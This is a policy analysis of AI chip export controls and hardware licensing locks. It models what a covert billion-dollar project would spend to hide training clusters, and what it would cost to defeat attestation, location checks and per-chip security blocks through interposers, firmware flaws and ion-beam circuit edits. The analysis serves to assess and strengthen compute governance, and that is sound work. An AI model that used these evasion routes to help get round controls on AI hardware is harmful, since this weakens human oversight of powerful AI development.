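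On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. The tool will verify which chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about the number of chips in one of the largest clusters that O'Gara and colleagues describe.

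The announced software helps most with companies that have a continuing relationship with Nvidia, such as a cloud company that wants next year's chips and so has good reason to keep the software running. A shell company that buys through a reseller and expects to vanish has no such reason, and Huang himself says the diversion happens several sales away from Nvidia. Unless every later buyer must also run the software, it will mostly monitor companies that are unlikely to divert chips.

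The agent also runs on machines that the suspect controls. The suspect could switch it off, and Nvidia would then see only that the chips had stopped reporting. To make the chips appear to be somewhere else, the suspect would still have to obtain their identity keys or find a flaw in the software. That is probably too much trouble for a reseller, but a project with a billion dollars would at least investigate it.

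### Industry's objections and the cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that in private talks, Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026 makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain for simple location checks. Neither side in this dispute seems to have tested whether such checks can resist a determined owner.

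Critics also worry about security and sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would add weaknesses that attackers could use against the systems the chips power. Some opponents compare the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that its text forbids backdoors of that kind. Foreign customers may still distrust American tracking, as China's cybersecurity regulator does, and Transformer notes that this could help Huawei sell its chips.

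Cost is a weaker objection. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new trusted servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year (own arithmetic). The first figure can't cover a network of that size. A regulator might avoid much of the expense, since a demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers. Even $12.5 million a year is small beside a trade that may have been worth $1 billion in three months.

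Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the bill's three methods in September 2026 and found that signals from the chip were the cheapest, according to Infobae, which relays MIT Technology Review. The same report describes them as the hardest to evade. If both are right, Commerce would have little reason to settle for audits or declarations alone, except to spare the industry from changing its products.

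### Customers who never touch the chip

A customer who rents chips doesn't need to defeat a location check. If a developer in Beijing uses chips in Malaysia over the internet, the check correctly places the chips in Malaysia. In his opening statement at the Senate hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The full statement, in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), lists remote access, smuggling and third-country intermediaries as ways around the controls.

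The BIS rule of November 2026 covers this route once a customer gets more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Capacity in linked data centres that share workloads counts towards the same limit, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

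The limit is far below Petrie's 10,000 chips, but a customer who stayed just under it could still repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run, which took about 115,000 chip-days, in about five months (own arithmetic, treating an H100 as equal to DeepSeek's H800). A company could also rent through several front companies, each under the limit. Under the rule, data centres must look for indirect Chinese ownership, but they would have to detect the same kind of shell company that has fooled chip exporters.

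In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added a licence requirement for physical exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027 (own arithmetic), to obtain a licence. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

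BIS's authority over rented computing is still in doubt. The agency maintains that its rules have prohibited such services since 2023, but National Law Review is openly sceptical of this claim. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the matter by letting Commerce require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House has passed the act. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure headed for the defence bill, also covers remote access, and Nvidia says it supports giving the November rule explicit legal authority.

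The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese customer could rent thousands of chips for that purpose and train a language model on them at night. A location check would not reveal the switch, because the chips would send the same signed replies from the same building.

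## What could a covert project with a billion dollars do?

Petrie assumes a clandestine project with $1 billion and a security goal that starts at 10,000 chips, but he doesn't check whether the money would buy that many. Nobody yet sells chips with his security blocks, but 2026 prices for ordinary accelerators allow a rough check.

### The price of a chip in its rack

Server makers sell the B300, one of Nvidia's best accelerators, in machines that hold eight chips. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, gives an American price of about $550,000 a machine, or $68,750 a chip. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* puts it at around $400,000 a machine, while Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million. Cables, switches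 and storage might add 15% to the middle price of $550,000, though that percentage is an assumption.

The chips also need a building with power and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, everything except the computing hardware costs about $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $14,000 per kilowatt. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* lists a 72-chip rack of the same generation at 132 to 140 kilowatts. With some allowance for network equipment, that is about 2 kilowatts a chip, so these costs come to about $28,000 for each. Electricity adds only about $2,000 a chip each year, at the American industrial rate of 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour and assuming that cooling uses a quarter extra.

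The project would have to spend part of its billion dollars on staff and on defeating the control. This estimate assumes $100 million for each. The staff budget would pay 100 people $500,000 a year for two years. The budget for defeating the control is ten times the limit for an OC4 operation on RAND's scale. That would leave $800 million for chips and the building to house them.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
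|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | B300 at Chinese black-market price | B300 at US price | H100 at US price |
| Price of an eight-chip server | $3 million | $550,000 | $250,000 |
| Server cost per chip | $375,000 | $68,750 | $31,250 |
| Network and storage | $10,300 | $10,300 | $4,700 |
| Building | $28,000 | $28,000 | $19,600 |
| Electricity for a year | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Total per chip | $415,300 | $109,000 | $57,000 |
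| Chips bought for $800 million | 1,900 | 7,300 | 14,000 |
| Working chips, if the attack ruins one in five | 1,500 | 5,900 | 11,200 |
| Power, including cooling | 5 MW | 18 MW | 25 MW |

(Own arithmetic. The H100 column assumes 1.4 kilowatts a chip and takes the bottom of the price range that IntuitionLabs compiled in August 2026.)

Only the high case reaches 10,000 working chips, and those are H100s, whose successor Nvidia released in 2024. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long a chip generation stays useful for leading AI development implies that the H100 will stop being useful for that purpose between late 2026 and late 2028. A project that started now and spent two years on the attack would therefore probably finish too late. In the middle case, the project would get only about 9,200 chips even if it spent the whole billion on chips and the building to house them. It would need nearly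 $1.6 billion to buy the 12,500 chips in the earlier specification and still pay for staff and the attack.

The middle case is sensitive to the server price. At $400,000 a server, the project could buy about 9,100 chips, and at $1.2 million, fewer than 4,000. A locked chip would also belong to a later generation, which may cost more. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate equal to about $108,000 for each of the rack's 72 chips, excluding the cost of any building.

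The low case uses the price that traders in Shenzhen quoted in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, puts the markup at five to six times the American price. A buyer may not be able to get hundreds of servers at that price. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports warnings that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers, and one reseller told the South China Morning Post that the machines had long been out of stock. The premium was also much smaller in July 2025, at about 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. That article describes one seller with sales of almost $400 million, or 6,500 to 7,600 chips at the prices of the time (own arithmetic). A project in a country where Nvidia's partners may sell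 freely would pay no such premium.

All three cases are far smaller than the largest AI sites. Quartz (2026) reports that Epoch expected five data centres of a gigawatt or more to come online during the year, each more than 50 times the size of the middle case. The project would also fall further behind during a two-year attack. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would grow elevenfold in two years (own arithmetic).

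But the project could easily match older work. If a B300 trains twice as fast as the H800s DeepSeek used, the 5,900 chips of the middle case could repeat the V3 run in about ten days, and the 1,500 chips of the low case in a little over five weeks (own arithmetic, assuming that the work divides perfectly). A billion dollars is therefore enough to train something like the leading models of 2024, even at black-market prices. Such a project is too small to rival the most capable systems, but if the regulator fears a model of moderate size trained without safeguards, a threshold of 10,000 chips is too high.

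### What secrecy costs

Buying the chips secretly is relatively easy. The smuggler described earlier got 2,400 chips through one shell company, so three or four such companies could get enough for the middle case. Secrecy is harder to keep afterwards, because all the chips have to go to places with enough power and cooling, where one curious supplier could connect several orders.

Constructing a private building to hide the chips costs more than leasing space. Wing VC puts the rate for leased data-centre space at about $196 per kilowatt per month. At that rate, a year's lease would cost $4,700 per chip instead of $28,000 for a new building, and the project could afford about 9,300 chips instead of 7,300 (own arithmetic). But a landlord knows who is paying and can see what is in the racks, so a project that builds for privacy gives up about 2,000 chips. It may also lose time. CRE Daily's *Data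 Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports that some electrical and other equipment now takes more than two years to arrive, and two years is the whole period allowed for the attack.

The number of people who know the secret matters more than either. If each insider has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, a group of 100 has an 87% chance of a leak within two years, and a group of 20 has a 33% chance (own figures, assuming that insiders act independently). A sensible manager would therefore tell the electricians and most of the programmers nothing about licences, but the hardware specialists would have to know because they open the chips. The project also can't advertise for these specialists. People who have taken apart modern processors tend to work for chipmakers, a few specialist laboratories or governments, where colleagues notice when several leave at once. Petrie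 and Aarne list rewards for whistleblowers among the defences that work from outside the chip. A reward of a few million dollars would cost little compared with any of the hardware measures, and it would raise the chance that each insider talks.

The project also can't ask the manufacturer for help with repairs. Large clusters break down often. Meta's run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. At the same rate, a cluster of 5,900 chips would stop about three times a day (own arithmetic). Nvidia told Reuters that it gives diverted systems no service or support. The black market continues anyway, and Tom's Hardware infers from the number of smuggled chips in China that buyers have found repairers. But a repairer who opened one of the project's servers would be one more person who knew its chips had been altered.

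### Finding the site

A regulator can also look for heavy electricity use. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open model from 2022. The middle case would use about 120 times as much (our calculation), steadily, day and night. Power companies already meter this use, but it is hard to tell an AI cluster from a cold store, a bitcoin mine or a weather-forecasting centre. Ansari notes that power records alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from these records.

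Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, and ordinary satellite images can show cooling equipment and new construction. Epoch AI dates the growth of American sites partly from air, water and building permits. These methods work well on the sites in its dataset, but it includes only sites that companies have confirmed or that strong evidence already connects with AI, so it can't show how many hidden sites the methods would miss.

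One entry in Epoch's data, as reproduced by Globaia, suggests that satellite images might not reveal such a project. It describes a cluster in a single building that draws 17.3 megawatts and cost about $0.66 billion, very close to the middle case. The July 2026 note records no significant change to the building since an August 2025 image. If a project took over an existing factory or warehouse with a strong grid connection, satellite images would show little sign of it except extra cooling units.

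Splitting the cluster would make it even harder to find. Ten sites drawing under 2 megawatts each would look like ordinary industrial customers. Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. But Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and one system whose sites synchronised only every 38 minutes. Nobody has shown that such training works for the largest models. Splitting the cluster also requires more buildings, leases and caretakers, any of which could expose the project.

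### Volkswagen and Aum Shinrikyo

The dozens of Volkswagen employees whom Petrie and Aarne mention helped fit diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The fraud ran for years and was exposed after researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of cars on the road in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception the following year.

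Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that dozens of engineers can keep a technical secret, at least inside a large company where they have ordinary jobs and the illegal part is a few lines of code. A covert chip project would also have to buy laboratory equipment through fronts and explain why it uses 18 megawatts of electricity. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by running a different test from the regulators' one, whose form the company knew in advance. Chip inspections would be open to the same kind of fraud if inspectors always checked the same 50 chips in the same way.

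Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, ran a secret weapons programme. Its chemists made the nerve agent sarin, which the group used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. But its large chemical plant never reached its planned output, and its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. Aum relied on scientists from among its believers, who were less likely to talk but did not always have the skills the work needed. A covert chip project would face the same choice between hiring people it trusts to keep the secret and hiring people with the most expertise.

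Before the subway attack, neighbours had also complained of fumes from Aum's compound, in the summer of 1994, and investigators had found traces of sarin in the soil nearby. The police did not raid the compound until two days after the attack. Power records and heat images would likewise be of little use to a chip regulator who had no authority to enter a building, or who needed six months to get it.

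Both cases became known because they failed. They show that covert technical efforts can grow at least this large, but they are weak evidence of the upper limit, since nobody can count the projects that were never discovered.

### Who would run it?

The easiest covert project to imagine is a company in a country that doesn't enforce the rules. It could lease a building and hire engineers under its own name, and would need to hide only from foreign regulators and from suppliers who fear them. At some point it would stop being covert and become an overt private adversary, a category that Petrie leaves out.

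A criminal group is less likely to run such a project. One trader told the New York Post that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month from selling AI chips, according to Hindustan Times. Even if that figure is right and all of it is profit, a group would need more than five years to save $1 billion. It would then have to give up a profitable trade to train a model. Criminals would more likely develop a way to unlock chips and sell it to many smaller buyers, who would share the cost of the research.

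The third candidate, an AI developer evading a future ban, is the most troubling because it would already own the chips. In the middle case, servers and networking take up about $580 million and the building another $205 million (own arithmetic). A developer with an existing data centre would pay for neither and could spend almost the whole billion on the attack. It would also already employ hardware engineers, and its electricity bill would not look unusual. Its weakness is the risk of whistleblowers, which Petrie and Aarne identify. Many of its staff would know about the ban, and some would have supported it.

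### A state behind a private front

A government may also fund or equip a project that is private on paper. The project then gets access to the state's laboratories, and possibly its secret knowledge of security flaws, while the government can deny involvement if someone discovers the project. The state doesn't need to provide much money, because its specialists could use a few hundred chips to work out how to defeat the control and then pass the method on.

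Deniability weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, the attacker expects to gain $500 million. If a front company takes most of the blame, so that the attacker expects to lose $1 billion if caught instead of $5 billion, the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 10% to 50%. If it expects to lose less than $500 million, even an inspection regime that always caught it would not deter it (own figures).

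Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a project is private or state-backed. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting, reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia products over two years, nearly five times Petrie's example budget. Hindustan Times reports that American intelligence officials told Congress that a former Megaspeed executive had been in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer. Nobody has charged her with wrongdoing, and such contact doesn't establish that a state paid for or directed anything. A regulator would therefore have to guess which threat model fits such a company.

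A designer can't infer an attacker's skill from its budget. A covert project that sets aside $100 million for the attack might get $100 million worth of work, or a state might supply ten times that much work for free.

### Would it attack the chips at all?

The project could rent chips instead. Freedom Bunker cites an American rate of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November 2026, and *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes Asian operators looking for new customers. At that rate, $800 million would rent 12,700 B300s for a year, and repeating DeepSeek's V3 run would cost about $10 million, a tenth of the sum reserved for defeating the control (own arithmetic, again counting a B300 as two H800s). The project would have to deceive a cloud company about its identity, which is much easier than altering thousands of chips.

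A covert project could also buy chips without locks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware with built-in guarantees would displace older chips in leading AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work on it. If they started in January 2027, unlocked chips would stay useful until between 2030 and 2034. Chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers would extend that period, since an American licensing rule wouldn't put locks in them.

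The choice between buying unlocked chips and attacking locked ones then depends on the difference in price. In the middle case, the attack and the ruined chips add about $44,000 to the cost of each working chip, or 64% of the ordinary server price (own arithmetic, assuming that locked chips sell at that price). Buying unlocked chips would be cheaper at the 50% premium of July 2025, but attacking locked ones would be far cheaper at the premium of November 2026. So an operating licence becomes worth attacking only once the other controls work well enough to make unlocked chips scarce.

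A smaller run might also be enough. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. A group that started from a model whose weights anyone can download might need a few hundred chips, far fewer than Petrie's design tries to protect.

All this makes the covert billion-dollar project an unlikely attacker for the next few years. Petrie treats it as the primary threat without arguing for that choice, but there is a reasonable case for it under a mature licensing system, in which cloud companies check their customers and most good chips have locks. Unlike a state acting openly, such a project has a limited budget and fears inspection, so a designer can test a control against it and expect cheap measures such as seals and whistleblower rewards to help. However, the description should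 assume that the project already owns its chips, because buying chips uses up most of the billion, and a developer under a ban wouldn't have to buy them. It should also assume that the project can use a state laboratory, because a regulator can't reliably rule that out.

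## What does it cost to unlock ten thousand chips rather than one?

The covert project in the middle case set aside $100 million for defeating the control, or $10,000 for each of 10,000 chips. That could be far more than it needs or far too little, depending on how much of the work it has to repeat on every chip. A simple model keeps the two kinds of cost apart:

total cost = F + N × (a + v)

F is the fixed cost of finding an attack that works, including salaries, laboratory time and the chips researchers ruin while learning. N is the number of working chips the attacker wants. For each working chip, a is the cost of applying the attack and v is the value of the chips ruined in the process. If the attack leaves 80% of chips working, v is a quarter of a chip's price, because the attacker loses one chip for every four it unlocks. If only 10% survive, v is nine times the price.

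Two hypothetical attacks target a chip that costs $68,750, the price in the middle case. The first, a laboratory attack, costs $5 million to develop and $50,000 per attempt, and it leaves 80% of chips working. The second uses a software flaw that costs $20 million to find and $10 per chip to exploit, and it leaves every chip working.

| Working chips wanted | Laboratory attack | Software flaw |
|---|---|---|
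| 1 | $5.1 million | $20 million |
| 100 | $13 million | $20 million |
| 10,000 | $802 million | $20.1 million |

(Own figures, chosen to show the effect of scale.)

A thief who needs one chip would choose the laboratory attack, but anyone who wants more than about 190 would do better to look for the flaw. With $100 million, the covert project could unlock only about 1,200 chips in the laboratory.

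O'Gara and colleagues use the same idea to define tamper resistance, which raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers, but not all the relevant ones. A designer needs actual prices to use that definition. In 2024 *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* called for precise costs of physical attacks, so that designers could reason about what an attacker stands to gain. Researchers who have published attacks since then usually give a price for the equipment. They say less about how many hours the work took and how often it failed, and those figures matter more at 10,000 chips.

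### When one flaw opens every chip

A class break is a flaw that, once found, lets an attacker unlock every chip of a type at little extra cost per chip. In the model, this means a and v are close to zero, so F is nearly the whole cost. The software flaw in the table is a class break.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, a generation of AMD server processors. The researchers extracted the secret seed from which a processor derives the keys that sign its attestations. Each processor has its own seed, so an attacker must run the attack on every machine, but nobody has to open a case or solder anything. The keys normally also prove which firmware version a processor runs, so someone who holds the seed can make an out-of-date processor look fully updated.

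That last result matters for the usual remedy for a firmware flaw, in which the manufacturer issues a corrected version and a regulator can refuse licences to chips that don't install it. The attacker then has to pay F again for a new flaw. But this works only if the regulator can tell which chips have the update. If the secret that chips use to prove they have it leaks, the regulator may have to stop trusting the whole generation, including the chips of owners who have done nothing wrong.

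An attacker can't know in advance whether a class break exists or what it will cost. A team might spend $20 million and find nothing. A designer can have a test laboratory measure a and v by attacking a few dozen chips and counting how many survive, but the laboratory can't measure the cost of finding an undiscovered flaw. Estimates of F are therefore the least reliable numbers in any security claim for a chip-level control.

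### The attacks of 2025

The best recent evidence on F comes from three academic attacks on confidential computing, which walls off part of a processor for a customer's data. All three require physical access to the server and use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

The figures below come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the Belgian university KU Leuven, Intel, and *TEE.fail*, a 2026 conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues.

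| Attack | Equipment | Systems affected | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel server processors with DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD cloud servers | Access to protected data; on Intel, the power to alter it |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD server processors with newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD |

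Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues cut it to less than $1,000 by using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted the key from an Intel machine that had the manufacturer's fully trusted, up-to-date status, and with that key they could sign false statements about any machine. They also passed Nvidia's confidential-computing attestation while running work on a GPU with no protection, and presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own.

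Equipment is only a small part of the fixed cost, F. The poster has six authors. If each worked on the attack for a year at a cost of $200,000, F was about $1.2 million. Suppose a regulator relied on the attestation key in each server's main processor, and an attacker had to spend $2,000 a server on equipment and a technician. Ten thousand accelerators fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, so the whole job would cost about $3.7 million, which the covert project could pay 27 times over (own arithmetic and assumptions).

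The attacker's job is even easier when many machines share a secret. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, which kept its master key in the protected memory of every participating server. They got the key by opening one server. If a chipmaker put the same secret in every accelerator, a slow laboratory attack on one chip would defeat the control on all of them.

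The manufacturers don't dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because, like Intel, it treats such physical attacks as out of scope. So neither company intends to raise the price of these attacks on its current processors.

The researchers attacked server processors whose makers had excluded physical attacks from their threat models from the start, so the costs of those attacks are a poor guide to the cost of breaking a chip built to resist its owner. An H100's memory also sits in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer of this kind. Chuang and colleagues got round Nvidia's attestation through the server processor beside the GPU, and didn't extract a key from the GPU. Their attack would defeat a location check that relies on the server processor,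 but not one that relies only on a secret inside the GPU.

### What followed in 2026

The underlying weakness is still there. On both Intel and AMD servers, the same data stored at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, and an attacker can learn from the repetition. Intel's older protection for consumer processors varied the encryption with every write. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel gave up this variation partly for performance reasons, and Chuang and colleagues add that the change let Intel increase the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update can repair the encryption in processors already sold, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026.

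Many users of the technology have turned to other kinds of assurance. Some blockchain projects now check that a server is in a known cloud company's building, or accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it physically holds. These measures suit a customer who trusts the machine's host more than its hardware, but an owner's assurance about its own machine doesn't help a regulator who suspects that owner.

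New schemes still tend to leave out physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026) lets a developer prove facts about a large AI model using Intel processors and Nvidia's H100. It assumes an attacker who controls the host machine's software, but excludes interposers and swapped GPUs. That is reasonable for research on attestation, but a government that adopted the scheme for a treaty would have to add the physical protection itself.

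Some memory chips contain counters that can only go up, which should stop an owner from restoring a computer to an earlier state. This protection matters for licences, but *Hello Again* (2026) reports flaws in commercial counters of this type and in the ways Intel and AMD use them. The AMD flaw can be exploited even when the memory chip itself is sound. The attack in the paper targets a Windows PIN, since an attacker who can roll back the record of failed guesses can keep guessing. Petrie worried about the same kind of rollback in his 2024 firmware scheme.

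### Thousands of separate checks

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to raise the cost per chip, a, so far that the attacker can't afford a large N. A defender usually has to protect every weak point, because an attacker needs to find only one. Petrie argues that a chip lock can reverse this, because an owner who wants a working chip would have to get past thousands of independent checks without breaking anything.

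Each security block performs a small job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending packets of data left or right according to the first digit of an address. When the block's allowance runs out, the calculation that depends on it goes wrong. Petrie suggests putting the blocks where a small delay wouldn't slow the chip down. The transistors that check the licence would sit right beside the ones that do the useful work, so anyone trying to remove the licence check would risk damaging the circuits they want to use.

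The blocks share a messenger, such as a small controller already on the chip, that collects their random numbers and returns their licences. The messenger needs little protection, because an attacker who takes it over can withhold licences but can't forge them. The traffic is modest, at about 10 kilobytes a chip by Petrie's estimate, although 10,000 blocks at 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes. To renew 10,000 such chips, the authoriser would have to sign 100 million licences, which would take a server just under three hours at 10,000 signatures a second (own arithmetic).

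The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator adds about 70, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. This assumes that the blocks' share of the transistors equals their share of the area, which is close enough for a first estimate.

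Nobody appears to have built such a chip. In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", his category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a hardware switch that disables or slows GPU systems when an outside monitor sends an encrypted trigger. The design is meant to stop anyone from bypassing the switch through software. It doesn't test Petrie's central idea that an owner with a laboratory can't profitably remove thousands of checks from the chip itself.

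### Fifty million edits

The most direct way to remove a check is to alter the circuit. A focused ion beam machine fires charged atoms at a chip to cut or add tiny pieces of material, and engineers use it to repair prototypes. O'Gara and colleagues note that these machines are becoming more accessible. One estimate from an online forum is that a single edit takes under an hour, excluding preparation, on a machine that rents for $100 to $350 an hour.

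Petrie says in one place that an attacker must get round every block and in another that the attacker must disable the majority. This estimate uses the majority, which is easier for the attacker, and so assumes disabling 5,000 of each chip's 10,000 blocks. If each edit takes an hour and disables one block, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 50 million machine-hours. That would require about 5,700 machines running continuously for a year, at a cost of $5 billion to $17.5 billion.

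The chips would also have to survive the edits. If each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 5,000 edits on a chip succeed is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7%. About 67 of the 10,000 chips would still work, so the owner would have to start with about 1.5 million chips to end up with 10,000.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Edits per chip | Time per edit | Success per edit | Machines needed for a year | Machine rental | Chips that survive, of 10,000 |
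|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 99.9% | 1 | $1–3.5 million | 9,990 |
| 500 | 1 hour | 99.9% | 570 | $0.5–1.75 billion | 6,100 |
| 5,000 | 1 hour | 99.9% | 5,700 | $5–17.5 billion | 67 |
| 5,000 | 1 minute | 99.99% | 95 | $83–292 million | 6,100 |

(Own arithmetic. It assumes that edits succeed or fail independently, that the attacker finishes every chip, and that machines never stop for repairs.)

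If each chip has only one check, one machine could make the necessary edits to all 10,000 in a little over a year. Preparation would cost more than the edits. If preparing each chip takes a day and costs $1,000 (own assumptions), the covert project would need about 27 preparation benches for a year and $10 million, which is well within its budget. Ansari calls editing or probing thousands of chips economically implausible even for highly capable actors. On these figures, that is true of Petrie's design but not of a chip with only one check.

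Far fewer blocks would be enough to make unlocking too expensive for the covert project. At $100 an edit, its budget of $10,000 a chip would pay for 100 edits, so unlocking a chip with a little over 200 blocks would exceed it. The other 9,800 blocks are a margin against better tools. The last row of the table shows why a designer might want that margin. If someone automated the work to a minute an edit and reduced failures to one in 10,000, the covert project could barely afford the machine time at the lowest rental price, though it would still lose about two in five of its chips.

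The owner might also unlock only part of each chip. Chipmakers already sell processors with faulty sections switched off. If a tenth of an accelerator could work on its own, the owner would need only 500 edits per chip, and at 99.9% success 61% of the chips would survive instead of 0.7%. He would need ten times as many unlocked chips for the same computing power, so he would save no machine time. But he would ruin far fewer chips (own arithmetic). Designers can prevent this by giving some blocks jobs that the whole chip depends on, such as moving data between sections.

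### Can anyone edit a current chip?

All of this assumes that an ion beam can make the edit. Petrie doubts that the most common machines can, because their beams are too coarse for the features on chips from generations below 7 nanometres. The generation names overstate the difficulty somewhat, since the closest wires on a "5-nanometre" chip are about 30 nanometres apart from centre to centre.

The toolmakers' specifications partly support him. Thermo Fisher, an American maker of laboratory equipment, designed one of its editing machines for chips at 14 nanometres and above, according to Electronics Online's *Thermo Scientific Centrios circuit edit system*. That excludes current AI accelerators. But Thermo Fisher's *FIB circuit edit using the Centrios HX Advanced Circuit Edit System* advertises a more precise model for the most advanced logic chips, including those with the newest type of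 transistor. This is a sales claim, but the chipmakers who buy the machine would notice if it didn't work.

Relying on small features alone would therefore be unwise. A well-equipped laboratory can probably make some edits to a current chip. But engineers who repair a prototype have the full design and may need only a handful of successful edits on a few samples, whereas an attacker would first have to work out where thousands of blocks are and how each one connects to its neighbours. That work adds to F, but he does it only once if every chip has the same layout. Nobody has published a success rate for thousands of edits on one advanced chip, so the 99.9% in the example may be much too high.

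Newer chips may be harder to edit. Greater density, smaller features and advanced packaging are making chips more difficult to inspect and test, according to Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*, which presents the company's own tools as the solution. Chipmakers will keep paying for better machines because they need to debug their prototypes, and an attacker can benefit from the improvements without funding them.

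### Are 40,000 transistors enough?

Ansari accepts that the blocks would take up little area but thinks that 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once designers add protection against other attacks, such as side-channel and glitch attacks. A side-channel attack infers a secret from something a circuit gives off, such as its power use. A glitch attack briefly disturbs the circuit, for example with a voltage change or a laser, to make it skip a check. He thinks well-resourced private groups could carry out both with commercially available tools. He notes that protecting smart cards and payment terminals against side channels has taken up area, power and design effort.

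The side-channel part of this objection carries little weight against Petrie's main design. Checking a signature requires only the public key, the random number and the licence, none of which needs to be hidden from the attacker, so the circuit has no secret to leak. It would apply to the block variants that do store secrets.

Glitches are a fair worry because an attacker can make a check fail without knowing a secret. Petrie proposes detectors that reset the allowance, and he recommends duplicate counters so that a single edit can't free a block. But his count of 40,000 transistors is almost entirely the signature circuit and doesn't appear to include these extras. He also relies on the number of blocks, because glitches are unreliable and an attacker can't easily disturb thousands of blocks together if they run their checks at random times. A glitch doesn't change the circuit permanently,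 so the attacker would have to repeat it after every restart.

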